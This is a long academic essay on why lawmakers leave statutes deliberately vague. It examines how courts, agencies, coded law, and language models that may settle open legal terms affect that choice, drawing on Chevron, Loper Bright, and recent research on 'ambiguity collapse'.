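In *Chevron*, the Supreme Court held that it made no difference why Congress had left a gap in a statute. The Clean Air Act required permits for new or modified "stationary sources" of pollution, and the parties disagreed about whether a source could be a whole factory or had to be a single piece of equipment. The Court said Congress might have wanted the agency's experts to decide, might not have considered the question, or might have failed to agree and left both sides to take their chances with the agency. The Court wrote that "it matters not which of these things occurred" and accepted the agency's reading.

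The reason a statute is vague affects what is lost when a later decision-maker closes the gap. Drafters who ran out of time did not choose to leave the question open, so a quick and sensible answer takes nothing from them. Legislators who could not agree may have reached the kind of bargain Sunstein describes, and a general answer soon after enactment would end it. Lawmakers who wanted to delegate chose a particular body, with its own expertise and procedures, and a decision by anyone else defeats that choice even when the answer is just as good. Drafters who did not know the best answer would presumably want one that could change as evidence came in.

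Nobody can identify the cause from a word like "reasonable" alone, and the survey suggests that several causes often operate together.

### Who may fill the gap after *Loper Bright*

The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Fishing companies had challenged a regulation that made herring boats pay for the observers they had to carry. The statute allowed the government to require observers but did not say that these boats had to pay for them. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that an ambiguity does not in itself delegate authority to an agency, since Congress may have been unable to answer the question or may never have considered it. Judges must therefore find the best reading themselves, although they may give weight to an agency's reasoning.

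The Court treated a statute differently if its best reading was that Congress gave an agency discretion, either by telling it to define a term or by telling it to regulate within the limits of a flexible word such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". Judges then decide how far the delegation extends and check that the agency reasoned properly, and the agency chooses within those limits. One law the Court cited requires the Environmental Protection Agency to regulate hazardous emissions from power plants if it finds this "appropriate and necessary". In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), the Court had already held that this phrase did not allow the agency to ignore the cost of regulating.

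US federal law therefore lets an agency fill a gap if the statute gives it that task, but a court decides what the statute means if it is merely unclear. Hoopes (2017) proposed a similar division between vague and ambiguous provisions, arguing that Congress would want courts to choose the best reading of ambiguous words. The two examples from the Supreme Court fit this division fairly well, since "appropriate" is vague and "stationary source" had two competing meanings.

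The congressional survey supports part of the ruling. Most staff said they did not always intend to delegate when a final text was ambiguous, and 88% said that a power to make regulations was always or often relevant to whether they meant an agency to fill gaps. A court that looks for a grant of authority is therefore considering something that matters to drafters. But the survey gives little reason to think drafters want judges to settle the remaining details, since almost all respondents expected agencies to do that.

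The Court also said that agencies have "no special competence in resolving statutory ambiguities". For *Working with Statutes*, Bernstein and Rodríguez (2025) interviewed dozens of agency officials and concluded that agencies are uniquely competent at making statutes work. Their evidence comes from officials whose authority the decision reduced, but who also know the most about the work.

Congress can avoid the problem by stating who should decide. *Chevron and Stare Decisis* (Barnett and Walker, 2024) gives examples from the Dodd-Frank Act, passed after the 2008 financial crisis. One provision bars courts from deferring to either of two financial regulators on certain rules. Another requires courts to treat the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's interpretations as if no other agency administered the law in question. Such provisions are better evidence of what Congress wanted than any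 interview, but Congress seldom writes them.

### The limits of asking drafters

The 137 respondents were volunteers from a population of about 650, and available records suggest they were older than their colleagues and had attended higher-ranked law schools. They may also have been more interested in how courts read statutes. Such interest could have inflated the share who knew about *Chevron*, but it is unlikely to explain why almost everyone named the need for consensus.

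A more serious problem is that Gluck and Bressman did not ask respondents what they meant by "ambiguity", which American lawyers often use for vagueness too. Courts have applied *Chevron* to words as ordinary as "student", in a dispute over whether hospitals owed payroll tax on the wages of doctors in training. If drafters thought such a word was clear, they did not leave it open on purpose. We therefore cannot tell from the answers how many disputed terms were deliberately vague.

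Both large surveys also took place while *Chevron* was in force. Now that it has been overruled, drafters who want an agency to decide have a stronger reason to say so in the text, perhaps with a word such as "appropriate", so their habits may have changed.

The percentages may not hold for other countries either. In Britain, a central office of specialist lawyers drafts the government's bills on instructions from ministries. Deliberate ambiguity does not seem peculiar to Congress, however. The EU's *Joint Practical Guide* for drafters warns that ambiguity introduced to solve a problem in negotiations can backfire, because the Court of Justice may interpret an unclear provision narrowly. The court did so in 1999, when it had to decide how often television channels could interrupt films with advertisements. The directive was unclear, so the judges chose the reading that restricted broadcasters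 less. The guide does not show how common the practice is in the EU.

Surveys can show that drafters sometimes leave terms open on purpose, and why. Showing that they did so with a particular word requires evidence from that bill's history, such as a number deleted from a draft or an earlier bill that failed because it defined the term, as happened with "business necessity" in 1990.

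## The argument that machines make the choice between rules and standards unnecessary

Some statutes are vague only because making them precise would have taken too much work. Congressional staff named lack of time as one cause of unclear text. If machines made detailed law easy to write and apply, lawmakers would lose this reason for vagueness. The legal scholars Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett expect machines to make the whole choice between rules and standards unnecessary. Their argument starts from an economic model of that choice.

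### What rules and standards cost

Kaplow compared the costs of rules and standards. Rules usually cost more to create, because lawmakers have to work out their content in advance. Standards usually cost more to use, because people need more advice before they act and courts have more to settle afterwards. Lawmakers pay for writing a rule once, but the cost of applying the law recurs with every case, so rules suit areas where similar cases are common. Kaplow added that people are more likely to comply with the law when they can find out cheaply what it requires, which is another advantage of rules.

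Some invented numbers illustrate the model. Suppose that writing a rule costs $500,000 more than writing a standard. Each case costs $5,000 under the standard and $1,000 under the rule, counting legal advice and the court's time. The rule saves $4,000 a case, so it recovers its extra cost after 125 cases (500,000 ÷ 4,000). The table shows what happens if AI cuts some or all of these costs to a hundredth.

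| What becomes 100 times cheaper | Writing the rule | One case under the standard | One case under the rule | Cases before the rule pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $500,000 | $5,000 | $1,000 | 125 |
| Everything | $5,000 | $50 | $10 | 125 |
| Only deciding cases | $500,000 | $50 | $10 | 12,500 |
| Only writing the rule | $5,000 | $5,000 | $1,000 | 2 |

Cheaper AI does not by itself favour rules or standards, because the effect depends on which costs fall faster. The legal scholar John McGinnis expects the cost of using the law to fall. In Law & Liberty's *Rules, Standards, and the Era of Computation*, he argues that better legal search and prediction make standards less uncertain, and so reduce their disadvantage. A legislature that used language models to draft detailed codes would be closer to the last row of the table. But lawmakers also have to work out what a rule should say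 and agree on it, and faster drafting does little to help them agree.

The number of cases can change too. If a ruling costs $50, people may bring disputes they would once have dropped, so a rule that needs 12,500 cases to pay for itself may reach that number.

When every cost falls by the same proportion, the savings from choosing the cheaper option shrink too. With 1,000 cases, choosing a rule over a standard saves $3.5 million at the original prices, but only $35,000 after a hundredfold cut. Machines could therefore make the economic difference between rules and standards unimportant. Lawmakers would then have more reason to choose on other grounds, including the benefits of vagueness.

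### From a goal to a command

*The Death of Rules and Standards* (Casey and Niblett, 2015) predicted a new form of law that would have the benefits of both rules and standards "without the costs of either". It called this form the *microdirective*, a command for one specific situation that is as clear as a rule and as sensitive to context as a standard. Lawmakers would state a general goal, and machines would translate it into a vast catalogue of simple commands for all possible scenarios. When a citizen faced a legal choice, a machine would send them the command that fits their situation.

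Montana's daytime speed law illustrates each step. The legislature might tell the machine to keep injuries low without slowing traffic more than necessary. The machine would use crash records to predict the effect of each speed for every combination of road, weather, vehicle and driver, and list the speed that best served the goal. On a dry, empty road in March 1996, a display in Rudy Stanko's car might have shown a limit of 78 mph. Stanko would have known the limit before breaking it, and the patrol officer would not have had to form an opinion about his speed.

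A microdirective has an advantage over the law that the Montana court struck down. It gives drivers more notice than any standard, and it prevents police from choosing whom to stop based on their own view of what is reasonable. Schneier on Security's *AI and Microdirectives* describes a less attractive possibility, in which people receive such instructions all day, nobody can explain how the system reached them, and prosecutors use each ignored instruction as evidence.

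By Kaplow's definition, a microdirective is still a rule because its content is set before the driver acts, though it is far more detailed than a legislature could write. Casey and Niblett's machine would therefore not end the choice between rules and standards. The legislature would only have to name a goal, as it does in a standard, and the machine would turn that goal into rules for everyone else.

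In 2016, the Canadian legal scholar Benjamin Alarie made a similar forecast of a "legal singularity", when large amounts of data and better methods of inference would "make legal uncertainty obsolete". Law would become more and more complete, until anyone could work out the result of a dispute from its facts. Alarie's interview with Tews (2026), in *Can AI Make Justice More Just?*, is about nearer prospects, such as faster work for lawyers and a legal system that more people can use. Those benefits require only cheaper and better advice, so a country could have them even if its statutes stayed as vague as they are now.

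### Stating the goal

To choose a speed for Stanko, the machine would need a value for how much delay is worth accepting to prevent one injury. Montana's legislators never specified one. They may have disagreed about it, and the phrase "reasonable and proper" let them pass the law without settling the question.

Coyle and Weller (2020), in *"Explaining" machine learning reveals policy challenges*, pointed out that this is a general problem for governments that use machine learning. These systems need explicit objectives, and stating them can expose trade-offs that had been implicit. Coyle, an economist, developed the point in an essay for Brookings, *The tensions between explainable AI and good public policy*. A government can design an emergency loan scheme for businesses without deciding whether its ultimate aim is to save jobs or to get the money back. People who disagree about whether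 prison is for retribution or rehabilitation can agree on sentencing guidelines. Sunstein described agreements of this kind, but someone has to settle the questions they leave open before an optimising machine can run.

Coyle's main example is the British government's attempt to award school grades without exams in 2020. Teachers submitted a predicted grade for each pupil and ranked the pupils in each class. An algorithm then adjusted the grades, giving most weight to the school's results in earlier years. Strong pupils at weak schools received lower grades and lost university places, while small classes, which were common in private schools, escaped the adjustment. The government dropped the results after a few days of protest. According to Coyle's essay, ministers had not publicly stated beforehand that the aim was to prevent grade inflation, and this aim conflicted with treating each pupil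 fairly.

The episode can also support the opposite conclusion, since statisticians could have warned ministers who would lose if ministers had stated the aim in advance. Coyle reports that some scholars welcome such openness about aims. For example, a legislature could tell a bail system to predict reoffending as well as it can while granting bail to equal proportions of different groups, and the system might still do better than judges. Coyle replies that this openness may eventually be healthy for democracies but would not resolve the conflict, and that compromises work by "politely ignoring inconvenient contradictions".

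Which side has the better argument depends on why the aim was unstated. If officials were hiding a choice they had already made, as in the exam case, voters gain from seeing it. If legislators had not made a choice, they must have the argument they had put off when they are required to state an objective, and they may end up with no law.

The need for an explicit objective also varies with the type of machine. A rule-coded program can apply the agreed criteria of a loan scheme without any ultimate aim. A system that optimises, like the one behind microdirectives, needs a numerical aim. A large language model can apply the word "reasonable" without a numerical definition, so its users can skip the stage at which Coyle and Weller expected the trade-off to become visible. This can lead to ambiguity collapse, because the model's answer still favours some drivers over others, in a balance that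 no legislator has chosen or even seen.

### Learning the goal from past decisions

If lawmakers cannot state the goal, a machine might infer it from how judges have applied the standard. Alarie's forecast depends on something like this, because the data that would remove uncertainty are largely decided cases.

*A Rule of Persons, Not Machines* (Pasquale, 2019) argues that automation works best in the fields that least resemble typical law. If the decisions in a field follow no intelligible pattern, a statistical model may still find correlations that predict them. If the field is perfectly orderly, programmers can write its rules into software such as TurboTax, which prepares American tax returns. Most areas of law lie between these extremes, and judges in them use what Pasquale calls articulable standards, which help them explain and justify a result but don't determine it in advance.

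One example is the American test for whether the creator of a work is an employee, in which case the employer normally owns the copyright. In *Community for Creative Non-Violence v. Reid* (1989), the US Supreme Court listed more than ten factors and said that none was decisive. Commentators soon tried to show that one factor, the payment of payroll taxes, settled the cases in practice. A predictive model could use more data to find which factors settle cases, and its predictions might be right most of the time.

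Different goals can produce the same record of past cases, so being right about those cases is not enough to identify the goal. Suppose a town has turned a thousand cars away from its park. That record fits a ban on pollution and a ban on dangerous traffic equally well. The two bans lead to different decisions only when somebody arrives on a skateboard, and the earlier cases don't show which decision is right.

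Records of decisions also contain patterns that no lawmaker intended. Pasquale cites a study in which judges granted parole more often just after a food break than later in the session. Other researchers have attributed at least part of this pattern to the order in which cases came up. A model trained to predict those judges' decisions would learn the pattern along with the law. Pasquale would rather use such findings to warn judges than to build a system to replace them.

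Pasquale thinks there is no fair way to extrapolate from past decision-makers' thinking to every new situation. Pasquale cites the "grid" that the US Social Security Administration uses in disability claims, which matches features such as a claimant's age and education to an outcome. The grid could have been a first step towards automating these decisions, but discretion was soon reintroduced to deal with the variety of sick and disabled applicants. The agency has nonetheless kept the grid for decades. The example therefore counts against full automation and in favour of using a table to settle ordinary claims and having a person handle the rest.

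Part of Pasquale's objection is out of date. He compared legal prediction with translation software that matched new phrases to old human translations, and complained that such methods give no reasons. A current language model can produce reasons for a case unlike any in its training data. But his demand that a particular person explain the decision and take responsibility for it does not depend on the technology. He imagines a traffic camera system that takes fines directly from drivers' bank accounts, with no appeal. No official's bias affects the fine, but responsibility has moved to the people who programmed the system, whom the driver cannot question.

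### Turning law into code

Casey and Niblett describe machines as translating legislative goals into commands, which suggests that the content stays the same. An experiment with one of the simplest laws gives reason to doubt that it does.

In 2013, Lisa Shay of the US Military Academy at West Point and three colleagues reported an experiment in which 52 programmers automated the enforcement of a speed limit. The programmers were third-year computer science students at the academy, according to Ars Technica (2013), in *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"*. They had two weeks to write a program that would detect violations and issue mock tickets. Each received the speeds that a Toyota Prius had recorded on a real commute, along with the speed limits on the route. Some were told to apply "the letter of the law". Others received a detailed written specification, which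 a computer scientist and a lawyer had checked.

The programmers worked separately, and for the same hour of driving their programs issued anywhere from no tickets to one for every sensor reading above the limit, as Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability* recounts. A police officer with a speed gun takes one reading, but a sensor takes them continuously, and the law did not specify whether a long stretch of speeding was one offence or many. The programmers also had to decide whether to allow a margin. Officers usually tolerate an excess of 5 or 10 miles per hour, and the Prius had gone over the limit on hills even when its cruise control was set to the limit. Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) reports that when Shay's team asked the programmers whether they would like to drive under their own programs, all but one said no, and she would agree only if she could add a secret exception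 for herself.

The students had no legal training, so their results probably varied more than a professional team's would. A good specification would also reduce the variation. But even with a rule that contained a number, the students still had to decide how to count offences and how much excess to forgive. Police officers had been making those decisions on the road. Whoever writes the specification makes them for everyone at once, and Shay and colleagues concluded that this person should have real authority to make rules.

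Legal training reduces the problem but does not remove it. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) describes earlier work in which legally trained people turned parts of the Australian Copyright Act into code. Their versions diverged unless they had first agreed on the key terms. Agreeing on those terms means interpreting the Act before any court has heard a case.

Electoral law shows how much can depend on these choices. Each programmer who implements a statute has to interpret its text independently. *One Vote, Several Parliaments* (2026) measured the consequences for an ambiguity in Italy's electoral law, using the complete data from the 2022 general election, and traced the differences to individual, named representatives. Few people would defend this ambiguity as useful, since voters need to know who has won, so the attempt to write code helped by exposing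 it. Trying to code "business necessity" would expose a disagreement that Congress already knew about, and the programmer would have to take a side.

Lawyers can check code against the statute, but the check is imperfect. *Catala* (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021) presents a programming language designed for statutes and tests whether French lawyers could read it after a two-hour course. The lawyers examined code for a piece of American tax law in which the researchers had planted an error. Seven lawyers said they could certify that the code matched the law, and two of the seven found the error. The researchers were encouraged, given how little training the lawyers had and how unfamiliar the tax law was. The result still gives officials reason to doubt that a legal review will catch a programmer's mistakes, let alone a debatable reading that looks sensible.

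Some supporters of executable law accept that legal texts can be deliberately vague. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) acknowledges this and calls ambiguity a feature of human language, because it lets context convey part of the message. The paper still asks lawyers to make the law executable.

### Formally verified law

Recent work tries to combine the precision of code with an acknowledgment that some legal terms are open. *Closing the Loop* (Heydari and Leowald, 2026) proposes a system in which a language model translates legal texts into a formal language based on Catala, and a separate program checks the translation by strict logic. The program's results would also serve as the reward signal for training better models. The idea of checking a model's output this way comes from mathematics, where language models propose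 proofs and a proof checker accepts or rejects each step.

Heydari and Leowald divide legal questions into two groups. "Bound determinations" leave no room for competing interpretations, and the system is supposed to prove that its answers to them are correct. Their example is calculating deadlines under German law. A one-month period from 31 January cannot end on 31 February, so the code ends it on the last day of February. If a deadline falls on a weekend or public holiday, it moves to the next working day. The checker can prove for every possible input that no deadline comes before the event that triggers it.

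For open-textured questions, such as whether something is reasonable or proportionate, the system certifies only the structure of the argument. Heydari and Leowald illustrate this with the limits on the US Congress's power to regulate commerce between the states. One branch of their version of the Supreme Court's test has five factors, including whether the regulated activity is "economic in nature". The language model marks each factor as supporting, opposing or neutral, and must write a justification. The checker confirms that the model has addressed all five in the right order and without contradicting itself, but it cannot confirm whether an activity such as growing a plant at home is economic.

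This claim is more modest than Casey and Niblett's, and it fits better with the reasons for vagueness. Heydari and Leowald want the system to show a human reader exactly where it exercised judgment. But the language model still fills in an answer at each of those points. A vague term stays open only if a lawyer or judge stops at that point and considers the alternatives, and a document with a certificate of logical correctness may not encourage that.

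The code's structure can also settle questions that the law leaves open. In Heydari and Leowald's code, if an activity is not economic, the regulation fails regardless of the other factors. The Supreme Court did not adopt such a categorical rule in *United States v. Morrison* (2000), although it noted that it had so far upheld regulation of activity within a single state only where the activity was economic. A checker that enforced the rule would reject an argument that the Court left open. Heydari and Leowald acknowledge the general danger, which they call the *specification gap*. If the code contains the wrong rule, the checker will verify a wrong conclusion. They would test the code against worked examples from legal commentaries, which should catch plain errors but cannot settle points on which the commentaries disagree.

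They also expect the open part of the law to shrink as precedents accumulate. Suppose a court has held that a park's ban on vehicles covers mopeds because their speed endangers pedestrians, even though people ride them for fun. A later court must then treat a fast motorised scooter the same way. But an ambulance raises a consideration that no earlier court has weighed, so the judge remains free to decide, and that decision will bind later courts.

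Standards do harden in this way, as Clermont observed, but settled terms can also become unsettled. One of Heydari and Leowald's own examples is whether a dredge is a "vessel" in maritime law. An American appeals court treated the question as settled because an earlier decision had held that a similar construction platform was not a vessel. In *Stewart v. Dutra Construction* (2005), the Supreme Court reversed the appeals court's decision and held that the dredge was a vessel. A system that had listed "vessel" as a settled term would have verified the appeals court's answer. Heydari and Leowald have not yet compared their design with other legal AI, so its practical value is still unknown.

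### Changing the law without new decisions

Casey and Niblett expect microdirectives to adapt to new situations "without further legislative or judicial action". This is harmless for some changes. If a road ices over, a lower speed limit serves the same goal as the old one, and nobody needs to vote on it.

Other changes affect the goal. People may come to care more about noise, or about cyclists, than they did when the legislature gave the machine its instructions. Judges who apply "reasonable and proper" can take such changes into account case by case. A machine that learns from crash records will apply the old balance more and more accurately until somebody changes its instructions.

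The machine would also learn little from the courts. If drivers obey their displays, no jury will decide whether 78 was reasonable, and courts will stop producing the human judgments from which a machine could learn about changing values. Alarie's more complete law has the same problem, because it needs data from the uncertain cases it would eliminate.

Pasquale relies here on *SEC v. Chenery* (1947), in which the US Supreme Court let a financial regulator develop a statutory standard through individual cases. The Court explained that an agency may lack the experience to justify "rigidifying its tentative judgment into a hard and fast rule". A machine could in principle also make tentative judgments and revise its catalogue every night, but it lacks the authority to decide that the public's priorities have changed.

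Avery (2026), in *Introducing the "Hard" Problem of Artificial Legal Intelligence*, asks whether law that AI creates or substantially shapes can have the legitimacy of law made by people, even if the AI reproduces human legal reasoning perfectly. Avery separates this question from problems such as accuracy and transparency, which are difficult but which we can imagine solving. The question is easier to answer for microdirectives if a legislature has chosen the goal and regularly reviews the results. It becomes harder as the goal gets vaguer, because more of the law's content comes from the machine.

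### Reasons the cost model leaves out

Kaplow's model includes part of Hart's argument from limited foresight. Information about future cases is hard to get, and a machine that predicts accidents well makes it easier to get. But that information, however easy to get, does not settle whether peace in the park matters more than a child's toy car.

Kaplow's model wrongly treats moral learning as a burden. It counts the hours that people spend working out what "good faith" requires of them as a drawback, while Shiffrin considers them a large part of the benefit. A microdirective would cut those hours to nearly zero. This would clearly help a driver who needs a safe speed, but it would be a loss for colleagues who would otherwise have had to discuss which jokes are hostile.

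A vague compromise gives the losing side in a political disagreement the chance to argue again in later cases. Under a complete catalogue of commands, that side could only try to change the goal, for which it would need the majority it lacked before. An economist could count political disagreement as part of the effort of writing rules, since negotiations take time, but that would leave out the losing side's chance to argue again.

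Microdirectives might prevent evasion better than ordinary rules do, because a machine could forbid a new scheme as soon as somebody asked about it. But a swindler who kept asking until the machine approved some version would then have an official command to show the court.

The model does include predictability, and microdirectives would make the law much more predictable for the person who receives the command. Raban's point about shared expectations concerns everyone else. A pedestrian about to cross a road must guess how fast strangers will drive. If every driver has a different limit based on facts available only to the machine, the pedestrian can no longer rely on a shared sense of what is reasonable and must wait for a command as well.

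## The argument that language models close open terms

*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) argues that language models can close open terms without anyone asking them to, whereas microdirectives would do so at lawmakers' request.

Suppose a statute lets officials accept a late application for "good cause", and an applicant missed the deadline after misreading a confusing letter. One official refuses the application because they think good cause means an event outside the applicant's control, such as a hospital stay. Another would accept it because they think good cause includes any honest and understandable mistake. Both readings are defensible. If both officials start following the same model's answers, one reading may disappear from the office even though no court has rejected it.

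### The premises

The argument assumes that some terms have several legitimate readings. Gur-Arieh and colleagues include both vague and ambiguous terms, but leave out words whose meaning is clear from context, like "grade" in Montana's speed law. A follower of Dworkin would object that even "good cause" has a right answer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues do not try to settle that dispute, but they note that most textualists, who hold judges to the words of a statute, accept that the legal materials sometimes leave a hard case undecided.

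The next premise is that a model tends to return only one reading. People usually do the same when asked a question, so the argument also needs a reason to treat models differently. Gur-Arieh and colleagues point to scale, confidence and procedure. Models are cheap and always available, so people take many kinds of question to the same system, and any tendency it has affects all the answers. People may also accept a model's polished prose as the final answer, whereas they would treat a friend's opinion as something to think about. Finally, when a court settles the meaning of a term, it has named judges, stated reasons and a route of appeal, which a model's answer usually lacks.

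The point about procedure depends on how people use the model. A court that publishes its reasons and hears appeals keeps its procedures even if a model helped with the draft. Officials can also abandon procedure without using a model, for example by refusing every late application out of habit.

Finally, the argument assumes that something valuable is lost when a model closes an open term. Gur-Arieh and colleagues concede that a model often has to choose one reading to be useful, and they object only where the choice causes a specific harm. Avery discusses the more radical possibility that law gets part of its authority from people deliberating together. If so, a model that listed every reading would still leave out that deliberation. Avery treats this as an open question, and the argument about open terms doesn't depend on it.

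### What the law could lose

Gur-Arieh and colleagues list nine kinds of harm, and five of them matter most for law. One of these five is that authority over meaning moves from people who answer for their decisions to the companies that build and deploy models. In an American negligence trial, for example, jurors often decide what a reasonable person would have done. Researchers have proposed "silicon reasonable persons", models that would predict the answer. In 2025 the University of North Carolina's law school held a mock trial with a jury of AI systems. If a real court relied on such a jury, the developers' training choices would influence what counts as reasonable care, and lawyers could not question the developers as they question potential jurors.

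A model's answer can also look neutral when it depends on a value choice. In *AI and Constitutional Interpretation*, Coan and Surden (2024) asked two models whether the Third Amendment to the US Constitution stops a state governor from moving into someone's house. The amendment forbids housing soldiers in private homes in peacetime without the owner's consent. ChatGPT answered no because a governor is not a soldier, while Claude answered yes because the amendment protects homes from government intrusion. Judges argue openly about whether to follow a text's literal words or its purpose. Each model's answer depended on that choice but did not disclose it to the user.

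*Lock-in* occurs when an early reading becomes the default because people keep reusing it. Suppose the office in the example asks a model to draft its guidance, and the draft defines good cause as an event outside the applicant's control. The office then redesigns its form to ask only about such events. A few years later, none of the applications in its files cite an honest mistake, and a model trained on those files would predict that applicants never do. Courts can delay lock-in by deciding cases on narrow grounds or by refusing disputes that reach them too early, whereas a chatbot normally answers whenever someone asks.

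*Monoculture* means that different models settle a term in the same way. American state courts can disagree about when a contract is unfair enough to be "unconscionable", and each can learn from the others' mistakes. If judges in every state consulted models with the same tendencies, the courts might come to agree without having persuaded one another.

The last of the five harms is that closing an open term breaks up coalitions that depended on it. If a model had given every employer the same definition of "business necessity" on the day the Civil Rights Act of 1991 took effect, one side of the bargain would have learned at once that it had lost. Gur-Arieh and colleagues add that diplomats leave clauses open so that states with conflicting interests can sign a treaty.

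Some evidence goes against the idea that vague wording brings opponents together. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026) measures a text's ambiguity by how much raters disagree about whether it permits each of a set of cases. If a share *p* of the judgments on a case are "yes", the disagreement score is 4*p*(1 − *p*), which is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when opinion is evenly split. A split of 27 to 3 scores 0.36. The text's ambiguity is the average score over all the cases.

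Dong and colleagues applied this measure to four online consultations, one on ride-hailing in Taiwan and three on climate policy in Austria. Participants had voted on each other's proposals, and software had sorted the participants into two opinion groups. None of the consultations showed a stable tendency for more ambiguous proposals to win more support from both groups, which would be expected if ambiguity helped people compromise. In a British experiment, an AI system wrote joint statements for small groups. People were less likely to agree strongly with the more ambiguous statements, but the amount of disagreement changed little.

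Language models acting as raters produced the ambiguity scores. In the one comparison with human raters, on 20 university speech policies, the models' scores correlated only moderately with the human scores (0.48). People who vote in an online consultation also have little reason to bargain, whereas legislators who cannot agree on wording may lose their bill. The findings are therefore evidence against the idea that vague wording wins over the public, but much weaker evidence against the idea that it helps legislators reach deals, which congressional staff described from experience.

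### Why models settle on one reading

A language model first learns from a huge body of writing, which contains many conflicting views. In *post-training*, its developers then adjust it with example answers or people's ratings to make it safer and more helpful. Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue that this stage rewards confident answers and penalises hedging.

Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) explain in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* how a small preference among raters can become a strong tendency in the model. In a common form of post-training, each answer gets a reward score, and developers train the model to score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. Suppose answers with the strict reading of "good cause" always score higher than answers with the lenient one, by an amount Δ. Ideal training multiplies the odds of the strict reading by *e*<sup>βΔ</sup>,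 where β is larger when the penalty is weaker. If the model at first gave each reading half the time, it will give the strict one 73% of the time when βΔ is 1, 95% when it is 3, and over 99% when it is 5. A slight majority among the raters can produce such a gap in scores, so the model may almost stop giving a reading that nearly half of them preferred.

Dierking and colleagues also tested the effect in three models, using questions about everyday decisions on which cultures differ, such as whether to put the individual or the group first. They trained copies of each model to favour one side. The models soon chose that side on nearly all new questions, even on topics that the training had left out. With further training, they became worse at giving the other side's answer on request. On most of the questions where they failed, they also failed to recognise which answer expressed the other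 side, though the experiments do not establish that one failure caused the other. Because the training was deliberately one-sided, the experiments do not show how far ordinary commercial models have narrowed.

Post-training may not be the only cause of convergence. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) reports that, given the right prompt, models already converge on preferred outputs before post-training, which then reveals and strengthens the pattern. *The One-Word Census* (2026), which compares answers from 105 models, cites earlier research on 26,000 open-ended queries that found repetition within each model and even more similarity between models. These findings make monoculture plausible in law, although the questions were not legal ones.

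The way an organisation uses a language model can narrow the model's answers further. A model can explain why a case is borderline, but not if the software around it accepts only "yes" or "no", as with some of the library and tax decisions that Gur-Arieh and colleagues discuss. Users also leave things out of their questions. An official who asks whether misreading a letter is good cause for missing a deadline may not mention what the deadline is for, so the model has to assume its purpose.

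### Three meanings of "collapse"

"Collapse" can mean three things. A model may decide one case, as every judge has to. It may read a term the same way in all cases everywhere. Or it may answer without recording the alternatives. Each of these affects the reasons for deliberate vagueness differently.

| Reason for vagueness | Deciding one case | Giving the same reading everywhere | Leaving no record of alternatives |
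|---|---|---|---|
| Limited foresight | No threat if the decision-maker sees the facts | Threat when circumstances or values change | Makes mistakes harder to find |
| Political compromise | Small threat | Greatest threat | Gives the losing side less to argue with |
| Moral learning | Threat if people ask before they think | Threat, because fewer rival views develop | Greatest threat |
| Evasion | No threat | Threat if schemers can test where the line is | Little threat |
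| Predictability for people without lawyers | No threat | Helps if people share expectations, harms if they differ | Little threat |

A language model does the least damage when it decides a single case. Hart wanted an official to decide whether a toy car counts as a vehicle once such a case arose, and a machine that did this well would serve his purpose. Moral learning is the exception, because even one answer can replace a person's own thinking if it comes early enough.

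If a language model applies the same reading of an open term everywhere, the danger is greatest where the term was left open as a compromise. A full record of the alternative readings would help the side whose reading was not chosen only if some decision-maker could still adopt one of them.

Leaving out alternative readings matters most to people who want to understand or challenge a decision. The applicant who misread the letter may not appeal if the refusal presents the strict reading as the only possible one. But saying less about borderline cases may help prevent evasion, because a swindler could use a detailed account of them.

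### Courts also harden standards

Human judges close open terms too, through the build-up of precedents that Clermont described. Legal scholars call this gradual hardening of standards into rules *rulification*. Coenen (2014), in *Rules Against Rulification*, illustrates it with a fairground sign requiring riders to be "mature enough to ride". A judge allows a thirteen-year-old girl to board. If the judge's only reason is that she is a teenager, other teenagers can expect to board too, and much of the standard has become a rule. If the judge relies on her age, size, behaviour and experience together, the decision is a much weaker guide to the next child's case. Either way, the standard becomes a little more specific with each new precedent.

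The US Supreme Court sometimes forbids lower courts to turn its flexible standards into fixed rules. In *Florida v. Harris* (2013), a state court had held that a drug dog's alert could justify a search only if the police produced specified records, including records of the dog's performance in the field. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this "strict evidentiary checklist" and told judges to consider all the circumstances. In *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), a patent case, it criticised two lower courts for their general approaches to injunctions, one too hostile and the other too favourable. Coenen found similar instructions in areas from copyright to compensation for flooded land.

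Lower courts cite these instructions when they refuse to create a new rule, though Coenen admits that some may be justifying a result they already wanted. Coenen concludes that such prohibitions can slow rulification but not stop it while courts follow precedent. Another drawback is that lower courts can no longer try out different rules, so the Supreme Court cannot learn from the results.

Courts close open terms all the time, and Coenen regards this rulification as normal and often useful, though it is a serious problem for anyone who thinks open terms should stay open for ever. But a precedent has known facts and published reasons, so a later litigant can argue that a new case is different, and a higher court can overrule it. A model's tendency exists before the first case arrives, and nobody can cite or overrule it. It may also be hard to detect, because a model instructed to weigh all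 the circumstances could still give one fact decisive weight, and its written reasons might not reveal this.

### The value of uniform treatment

Two applicants who misread the same letter should get the same answer, but the result may now depend on which official handles the file. A shared model could reduce this variation. According to Gur-Arieh and colleagues, supporters of AI in legal interpretation also argue that it would limit judges' discretion, including their freedom to choose whichever dictionary supports the result they prefer.

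Courts value uniformity too, but they often reach it after several courts have tried different readings and a higher court has chosen between them, knowing something about how each worked. A model would provide uniformity from the start. This helps with routine questions that courts have already settled, but when a term is new or disputed, people lose the chance to find out what is wrong with each reading. Applying a bad reading uniformly is also still unfair. If the model always requires an event outside the applicant's control, it will refuse everyone who misreads a letter, and most of them may be people who have difficulty reading.

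Models may not even provide the uniformity that their supporters want. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) found in controlled experiments that models' answers about the ordinary meaning of legal words were not robust and matched people's judgments moderately at best.

### Asking for several readings

A simple reply to the whole argument is that users can ask a model for more than one reading. *Artificial Intelligence and Constitutional Interpretation* (Coan and Surden, 2025) tried this with the question about the governor, and the models described several views and the assumptions behind them. One answer covered the literal text, its original meaning, the structure of the Constitution, privacy and the division of power between the states and the federal government. Models that can do this can still produce alternative readings, even if they leave them out by default.

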